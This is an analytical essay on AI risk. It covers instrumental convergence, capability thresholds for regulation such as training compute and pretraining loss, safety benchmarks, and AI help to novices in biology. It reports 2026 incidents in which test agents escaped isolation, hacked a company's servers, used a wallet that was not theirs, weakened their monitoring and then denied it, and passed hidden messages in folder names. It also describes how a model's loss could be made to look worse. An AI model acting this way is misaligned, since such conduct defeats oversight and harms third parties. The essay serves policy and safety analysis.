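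Bostrom allows exceptions to the thesis, such as a very simple system that couldn't hold a complicated goal. The thesis is also only about what is possible. It means we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely a real machine is to be unkind.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists five:

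- staying in existence
- keeping its present goals
- improving its own thinking
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

The paperclip maker has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without any particular wish to survive, because it would then make fewer paperclips. In the rest of the story, as Brookings retells it, the machine takes resources from everything else and treats people as a threat because they might stop it.

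A simple model shows why the thesis is plausible. Suppose an agent can bring about only one outcome if it is switched off, but can choose among three others if it stays on. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so three quarters of possible goals give it a reason to stay on. If it could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on, the proportion would be 99%.

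The main objection to applying the model to real systems is that developers don't choose goals at random. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour, and an agent asked to book a flight has a task that ends. Even random goals may not produce every tendency on Bostrom's list. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) and found that random desires tend to lead an agent to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open, but found no such tendency for the other items on the list. Gallow concludes that this is at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

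In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Müller and Cannon object that the two halves of the usual argument for existential risk from AI use "intelligence" in different senses. To outwit humanity, a machine would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth having. But the orthogonality thesis covers only skill at reaching whatever goal the machine already has. If a superintelligent machine could also reflect on its goals, it might notice that covering the world in paperclips is pointless.

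An AI system might notice that its goal is bad and give it up, but people often notice this about their own goals and keep pursuing them. A system could likewise understand moral philosophy fully and still act on whatever training had reinforced. Müller and Cannon are right that the thesis can't establish the risk by itself. To know how likely the dangerous combinations are, we have to look at what actual systems do.

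### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents, which had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym on isolated computers. Some found ways around the isolation, reached the internet, and used an internal software server as a message board to share discoveries. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

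The agents were persistent partly because they faced problems that might have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Many agents already had the expected answer, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra hacking gained them nothing.

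The incident is relevant to instrumental convergence because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, treats this kind of behaviour in OpenAI's models as an early form of instrumental convergence. An ordinary explanation also fits. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded agents for probing hidden files and system settings, so the agents may simply have learned to snoop. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes the same point in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), where he says that a scoring program that fails to detect a cheat still rewards it, which makes the next cheat more likely.

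The two explanations are compatible, because access helps with so many tasks that training on them can teach an agent to seek it. But they call for different remedies. Better scoring should reduce a learned habit of cheating, while a tendency that comes from competent planning itself would be much harder to remove. The incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around its access controls. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that wasn't its own and spent money from it to finish a task. Both models wrote in their reasoning that the act might be unethical or unauthorised, then went ahead. These are small, concrete examples of what Bostrom argued was possible, since the models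 raised the ethical question but were not restrained by it.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it. Other developers' agents may behave in similar ways. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The list can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many millions of tasks passed without trouble.

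None of these cases was a catastrophe, but they are informative, as near misses are in aviation. They also show how long a problem can go unnoticed. OpenAI learned of three of the June incidents only in August or September. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a wiki site to share tips on cheating, and that the company did not say in its statement when it had found out. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but a lack of reported near misses in earlier years is weak evidence that there were none.

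### Training can change behaviour without changing ability

Training experiments suggest that ability alone does not settle how an AI system behaves, and that developers can reduce danger without building weaker systems. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. In one, the models practised advising people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero in a quite different test, where the models themselves faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how the model should act and why.

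Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. The model then scored better on the test but behaved no better in separate audits. A company that looked only at the score would have thought it had solved the problem. Even for the more successful methods, near-zero misbehaviour on one fictional test doesn't guarantee good behaviour during a long task with access to real passwords.

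Training can also make behaviour worse. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users rewarded agreement, and the model became so flattering that the company had to withdraw an update. The experiment with warmer language models, described earlier, shows more clearly that behaviour can change separately from ability, because the models' benchmark scores hardly changed.

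Propensity can therefore improve or worsen while ability stays roughly the same, and it doesn't improve automatically as models get better at other things. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model may improve quickly at coding or mathematics, where success is easy to measure, and remain unreliable at tasks that need social judgement or reasoning about safety. It adds that some behaviour appears only over long tasks or when instructions conflict, so a short test can miss it.

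Developers sometimes slow down to work on safety. OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards, according to thezvi, who quotes Altman's remark that unreleased models had shown "various degrees of misalignment". No one had to decide whether Astra was AGI before pausing its training.

### Why breadth still raises the risk

General intelligence makes several kinds of harm more likely, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger. One reason is that a general system can make plans that use different skills. The break-in at Hugging Face required agents to find exposed passwords, combine several software flaws, write code and coordinate with each other. A program that could only find flaws would have stopped at the first step that required another skill.

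A broad system can also switch to another method when one is blocked. Suppose safeguards block each of five independent routes to a harmful result with 90% probability. A narrow system that can try only one route gets through 10% of the time. A system that can try all five finds at least one open 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). OpenAI saw this happen in July. Its security team rebuilt the software server, which erased the message board, without yet understanding what the agents had been using it for. By July 8, agents had built a new board by hiding messages in folder names and had found another way onto the internet.

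In this case, ability did overcome limits on access, because the agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. But they were working under reduced safeguards, on a server with an outside connection, and OpenAI eventually stopped them. Restricting access still works if the restrictions are designed for the system they have to contain, and they need to be much stronger for a system that can write its own hacking tools.

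The third reason is that an agent that can improve AI systems may speed up the arrival of every other ability, including dangerous ones, and leave less time to test each new model. Good's 1965 scenario, in which machines design better machines, is the extreme case. But the skills that matter in that scenario are fairly specific, such as programming, running experiments and judging which results are promising, and a model could have all of them without being able to transcribe a piano piece.

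### Is there a threshold?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thinks general intelligence is all or nothing, so danger won't rise gradually enough for developers to learn from each generation of models how to handle the next. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness in computers. A machine that meets a fairly simple set of conditions can run any program, given enough time and memory, but one that just misses them cannot. On this view, a mind either can form new concepts for any situation and plan with them, or it can't. One that can do this in mathematics can also do it in deception, so nobody can build a truly creative mathematician that is unable to scheme.

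In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, from December 2023, Ruthenis applies this to language models. Ruthenis thought they were safe because they lacked the human kind of generality, and that for the same reason they would never make outstanding discoveries. Ruthenis worried that developers would get used to thinking of language models as harmless, then remove that limitation with what looked like a small design change, without noticing that the reason for thinking them safe no longer applied.

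Critics reply that computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and that adding general planning methods to them didn't produce a sudden leap. They also argue that results can change sharply even when the underlying ability improves gradually. Suppose each problem a system solves leads it, on average, to solve r more. One initial success then produces 1 ÷ (1 − r) successes in total: 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, and 10 when it is 0.9. At r = 1 the total has no limit. If AI develops this way, current models do provide evidence about later ones, but extending the early trend in a straight line would greatly underestimate what later models can do.

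One commenter on Ruthenis's post points out that AI systems no smarter than people could transform research by working faster and more cheaply. The same commenter later calls "nearly no data" an overstatement and suggests that careful experiments on current models could teach us a lot about more powerful ones.

Events since then have weakened part of Ruthenis's case. Systems that developers still call language models have proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and have planned an intrusion over several days. Ruthenis could answer that these systems differ from those of 2023, since developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning and harnesses that let a model work for hours. That answer would fit the warning about small changes well, but it would also mean that these systems passed the threshold, if there is one, without the sudden jump in ability that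 would have made it easy to recognise. The steady growth of time horizons favours the critics. It doesn't settle the question, because Ruthenis expects a new general ability to be weak at first and hard to detect from outside.

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, doubts that the threshold for general intelligence is the right thing to argue about. An AI that could do everything a person can would certainly be a serious risk, but an AI that is extremely powerful in some fields and far below people in others might be one too. Someone who asks only when AGI will arrive could overlook the second kind. Sotala would rather ask which abilities future systems are likely to have, what tasks those abilities would let them do, and what the consequences would be.

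A commenter on *AGI is Here* suggests four levels of ability that could serve this purpose:

- copying itself to another server and earning enough money, honestly or not, to keep running
- replacing a junior office worker who works remotely
- replacing a junior AI researcher at a leading laboratory
- working in groups that police or security services would struggle to defeat

The commenter thought no model was close to any of the four in February 2026, because agents could do only about 12 hours of human work before needing help and couldn't keep learning from experience. By November the longest time horizons METR measured were more than twice that, and in July a group of agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. But even Astra couldn't carry what it learned from one run to the next.

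## Can a measure of general capability serve as a safety limit?

Governments and AI companies have to decide which models need close checking when no one yet knows in detail what those models can do. Testing a model thoroughly takes weeks of expert work, and some harms become visible only after release. A single number that tracks general capability takes much less work to produce. Regulators can compare it across companies, and developers can often estimate it before they finish building the model.

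A regulator may use a threshold score as a trigger, requiring any developer whose model exceeds it to run tests and report accidents. Developers may instead agree to treat it as a limit and build nothing beyond it. A rough measure does less damage as a trigger, because a harmless model that exceeds the threshold only creates some extra work for its developer, while a limit would prevent that model from being built. Either way, a dangerous model that scores below the threshold goes unnoticed.

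### Counting the operations used in training

Current laws mostly rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. For the pretraining of a language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations.

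The European Union's AI Act combines compute with generality. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but doesn't specify how wide. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested 10²³ training operations as a rough indicator for models that generate language, images or video. Under the guidelines, a model that can only play chess, for example, isn't general-purpose even if its training took more operations than that.

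The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

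California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

Compute became the standard measure because, for years, larger training runs reliably produced more capable models. Developers also have to reserve chips in advance, so they know before a run starts roughly how many operations it will take. But compute measures what goes into training, and better methods produce more capable models with the same amount.

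### Leading models below the threshold

Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. The same ability would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) collects the statement and reactions to it, and notes McCandlish's later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and guesses that the models below that level include several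 versions of Opus, the next size down.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better methods have contributed so much that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. His argument appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of figures that Anthropic published the same day. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵. If efficiency tripled every year, that tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress.

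Computing power is still scarce and expensive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Developers need a great deal of computing power for experiments that never become products. A threshold for single training runs misses much of this activity, even though the experiments produce the more efficient methods.

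The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements, many of which would rely on inspectors monitoring large computing centres. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the planners assumed, someone could train it in a smaller centre that nobody monitors. How serious this is depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since have tripled efficiency, so an equally capable model would now take about 10²⁶. If both guesses are right, a threshold just under 10²⁶ operations, which Fable 5 exceeded by a wide margin, would barely cover an equally capable model trained today.

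### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss, a model's average penalty for predicting text it hasn't seen, is closer to what regulators care about because it measures the result of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the words that actually come next:

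- "really" after "I": 0.2, a penalty of 1.61
- "like" after "I really": 0.5, a penalty of 0.69
- "chocolate" after "I really like": 0.1, a penalty of 2.30

The average penalty, or loss, is 1.53. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 4.6, so the model's predictions are as uncertain on average as a choice among 4.6 equally likely words. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of 1.30 and a perplexity of 3.7.

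In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a good predictor can give short codes to the words it expects and long codes to the words it doesn't. A word it gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a word it gives a probability of one in a hundred takes about 6.6.

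OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on code from its own projects that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 (a perplexity of 2.47), GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761 (2.14), and an unreleased model from November had 0.732 (2.08). Astra's pretrained model could compress the same code into about 16% fewer bits than GPT-4o's.

Most of the fall in pretraining loss is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more useful than GPT-4, so most of that improvement must have come from stages of training after pretraining.

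The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models have trained more heavily on code. OpenAI also acknowledges it used only a little test text. The acceleration is probably real, since Anthropic's loss curve also steepens in 2026, but its exact size is less certain.

### A limit on loss

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It summarises a wide range of abilities, it doesn't reach 100% and stop being informative as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also provide warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

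Companies can't yet compare their figures, as Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose the penalties for a page of text add up to 900. The loss is 0.90 if a company's software cuts the page into 1,000 tokens but 0.45 if another's cuts it into 2,000, even though the two models predict the page equally well. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and nobody thinks Claude 1 was better than Astra. An outside body could solve this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total penalty by the number of characters.

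Deciding where the limit should be is harder. Some text, such as a random password, is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss either, so a developer can't say that a loss of 0.70 is safe and 0.68 is not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarks that nobody had predicted where particular abilities would fall on OpenAI's chart.

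Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this matters little for now, because they would slow AI development at its present level anyway. That is reasonable for a pause of a few months, but someone would still have to connect pre-training loss to particular dangers to justify a lasting limit or decide when to relax it.

### The progress that loss misses

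Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan praises OpenAI for publishing its data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks. The most obvious is that such a limit would not account for reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining.

OpenAI's own models show how large the omission can be. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives their scores on the original index.

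| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Epoch's index ranks the four models in the same order, and its uncertainty intervals for them don't overlap, so the ranking doesn't depend on Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for how capable a model is, but not a maximum.

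Loss tracks the index much better on Anthropic's latest models. Ranking seven of them, from June to November 2026, by loss gives the same order as ranking them by the index, except for one reversed pair. The strongest, an unreleased model from November, has a loss of 0.225 and an index score of 186.3, compared with 0.237 and 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Loss can therefore be a good guide to capability while a company keeps its other methods fairly constant, but a limit based on loss would give companies a strong reason to change those methods.

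In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a limit would not prevent. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of their pretrained versions, which is how poorly they predicted text written after their training data ended. Ivanov then used a simple formula to predict each finished model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

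If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Starting from a score of 150, the best model would reach about 164 in two years instead of 177. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over. One reason to expect a smaller slowdown is that companies that couldn't improve pretraining would move money and researchers to reinforcement learning, probably speeding up progress there. On the other hand, some developers of open models train them on the output of stronger closed ones, and they might gain less from this if the closed models slowed down too.

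The choice of test text, which worried Ord, made little difference to Ivanov's estimate. Web pages, program code and a mixture of other texts all gave similar results.

### Making a capable model look weak

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Loss is particularly easy to make worse. Larsen et al. and Ivanov both give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because the penalty for a token with zero probability is infinite.

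An auditor would notice that trick, but a smaller version could also work. If a model gave the correct token a probability of one in a billion once in every thousand tokens, this would add 20.7 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.02, to its loss. That is about as much as OpenAI's models improved in a typical year before 2026.

A company could worsen its model's loss without deliberately cheating. Kaplan lists ordinary technical choices that can do this without weakening the finished model, such as changing how training winds down at the end or using a training goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company gives up almost nothing. But to lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and Kaplan thinks auditors would find the lie more easily.

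Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer may have hidden. They concede that what counts as manipulation may be unclear, for example when a company starts training models to predict several tokens at once. They still favour a limit because they expect that auditors would catch the worst abuses and that companies could then tighten the rule.

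### Would a limit lead to riskier training?

Kaplan's most important objection is that companies could stay within the limit by taking a smaller pretrained model and putting it through much more reinforcement learning. They might also move some next-token prediction into that later stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than allowing larger pretrained models, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the scoring program rewards, including cheating. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty ones.

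Kaplan supports this with the results of automated audits that look for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. Four models that went through the later stages of training together scored as follows, from the smallest to the largest:

- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

The larger models behaved better, perhaps because they drew broader lessons from the same training. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary. The comparison also omits small models with far more reinforcement learning than usual, the case that matters most.

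Pachocki's argument is about a different danger. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before acting. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, so a stronger pretrained model could plan something harmful without anyone seeing it. Kaplan agrees that this trend is real. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan replies that better pretraining will also improve the models developers use as monitors.

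That reply is only partly reassuring, because even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. It can check the model's actions for signs of that reasoning, but by then the model may already have done harm. Whether a limit on pretraining makes AI safer depends on which grows faster, the hidden planning that better pretraining allows or the unwanted behavior that extra reinforcement learning creates. Nobody has published an experiment that compares the two directly.

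### Several measures together

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures:

- a general capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- tests of whether the model can evade monitoring
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee

Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. This is essential because the models most likely to speed up research are often ones the public has never seen. In December, Anthropic was using its most capable model internally but not selling it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposes that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, to give evaluators time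 to test it.

The combination covers more than loss does, but each part has a weakness. The company can measure a capability score only after it has built the model, when stopping is more expensive. The score is also too imprecise for a sharp cut-off. A limit of 180 on Anthropic's index would allow Fable 5.2, at 179.4, and stop an internal model from September, at 181.8. Those scores are only 2.4 points apart, and Epoch's scores for recent models are typically uncertain by several points. The tests of monitoring come closest to measuring the danger, but a model also has the most reason to fail them on purpose.

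Any limit on training also lets companies keep discovering better methods without using them, a problem that Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If efficiency triples during a year-long pause, the first training run afterwards could benefit from all that progress at once. Someone could also steal the methods and use them during the pause. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into more efficient pretraining as well, though they think a delay is worthwhile even if faster progress follows.

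They also doubt that a limit on loss alone would last. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways to build more capable systems without crossing the limit.

### One dangerous skill

Even with a perfect measure of overall ability, a regulator would not know whether a model can break into a power company's computers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme that helped them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its release had caused much less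 alarm.

To hack a program, an attacker first has to find a flaw in it and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control or steal data. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the review, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, and well ahead of GPT-5.5. It was unclear whether it was much better at finding flaws in practice. Participants in Project Glasswing had reported many more flaws than usual, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. If a company pays for ten times as many searches and finds five times as many flaws, the total rises even though each search finds half as many on average.

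Britain's AI Security Institute also found uneven progress in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model continued the earlier trend on "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. It improved more on simulated attacks that take many steps.

An average over all hacking tests would have hidden these differences, and an index that also includes mathematics and office work would hide even more. These differences affect what defenders should do. If a model is mainly better at writing exploits, known flaws become more dangerous and installing updates quickly becomes urgent. If it is mainly better at finding flaws, software companies need to prepare for many new reports. A general score can still be useful for deciding which models to test for hacking, if the threshold is low enough to include models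 with unusual strengths.

### Safety tests that track general ability

A similar confusion can affect tests meant to measure safety directly. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated a general capability score for each of dozens of language models, using the first principal component of their results on ordinary benchmarks, and then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and more capable models generally did better on it. A company could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher score on a safety benchmark as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

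Resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, however, was only weakly related to general ability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers focus on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

A property can be important even if it correlates closely with general capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths because it knows more medicine is safer to ask about medicine. But its score isn't evidence that any special safety work helped, or of what the model will do when it has a reason to mislead someone. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately by first finding out what a model believed and then putting it under pressure to say something else. Larger models held more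 accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them.

The audit scores Kaplan published raise the same difficulty, because they improve in exact order of model size. Either larger models learn better behaviour from the same training, or the audit partly measures how well a model recognises that it is being audited. Comparing models of different sizes can't separate these explanations. A more informative experiment would start from one pretrained model, vary only its safety training, and compare how the resulting versions behave in the audit and in ordinary use.

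## Is expertise in AI risk still needed?

Someone has to design experiments like that one and work out what the scores mean. There are two arguments that this no longer takes a specialist. The first is that anyone can judge a system's danger from its evident abilities, and the second is that a generally capable AI can make that judgment instead.

### From a test score to a danger

Biology is a good place to check the first argument, because researchers have used both test scores and laboratory experiments to study the fear that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, contains practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. Later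 models also beat experts on a related test of laboratory knowledge. Of the 13 models compared in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the weakest scored 48.3%, against 31% for human experts.

Those scores are not enough to conclude that every chatbot user now has an expert virologist to call on, because results on similar tests are mixed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models it compared beat the average human score on a set of virology questions, but did worse than the median expert on a test where they had to explain how to fix a faulty laboratory method. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* adds that most biology tests "still measure what models know, not what they can do".

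A model's knowledge also has to reach the person using it. Zhang and colleagues had 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments do a range of difficult tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. About 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, much as in the British study of medical advice.

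All this evidence supports the fear, but it comes from work done on a screen.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether the advantage carried over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions for reaching them.

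The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of those without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks in the trial. The most notable gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though chance could explain that difference. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

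Test scores were therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with AI in 2025. However, the trial does not show that AI adds no danger.

### What a specialist sees in the result

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

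Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is consistent with some help or none, but it makes a fivefold improvement from those models very unlikely.

It also matters which step held people back. Better advice would change little if the problem was manual skill, but newer models could make a large difference if it was bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to find out which it was. One of the core tasks began with planning that people could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12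 finished the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 had followed a workable plan in their last attempt, and the models had often given wrong advice. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), not the 21% (12 out of 56) originally counted. If all 60 had received a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, compared with about 13 on the original count. The higher figure is probably too high, because people who spotted the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench, but the difference shows how much the interpretation of one step can change the forecast.

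Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. They did not run a new trial, so their work doesn't show how many novices would succeed with a current model. But their findings weaken the most reassuring interpretation of the 2025 result, which is that novices will fail for lack of hands-on skill however good the advice becomes.

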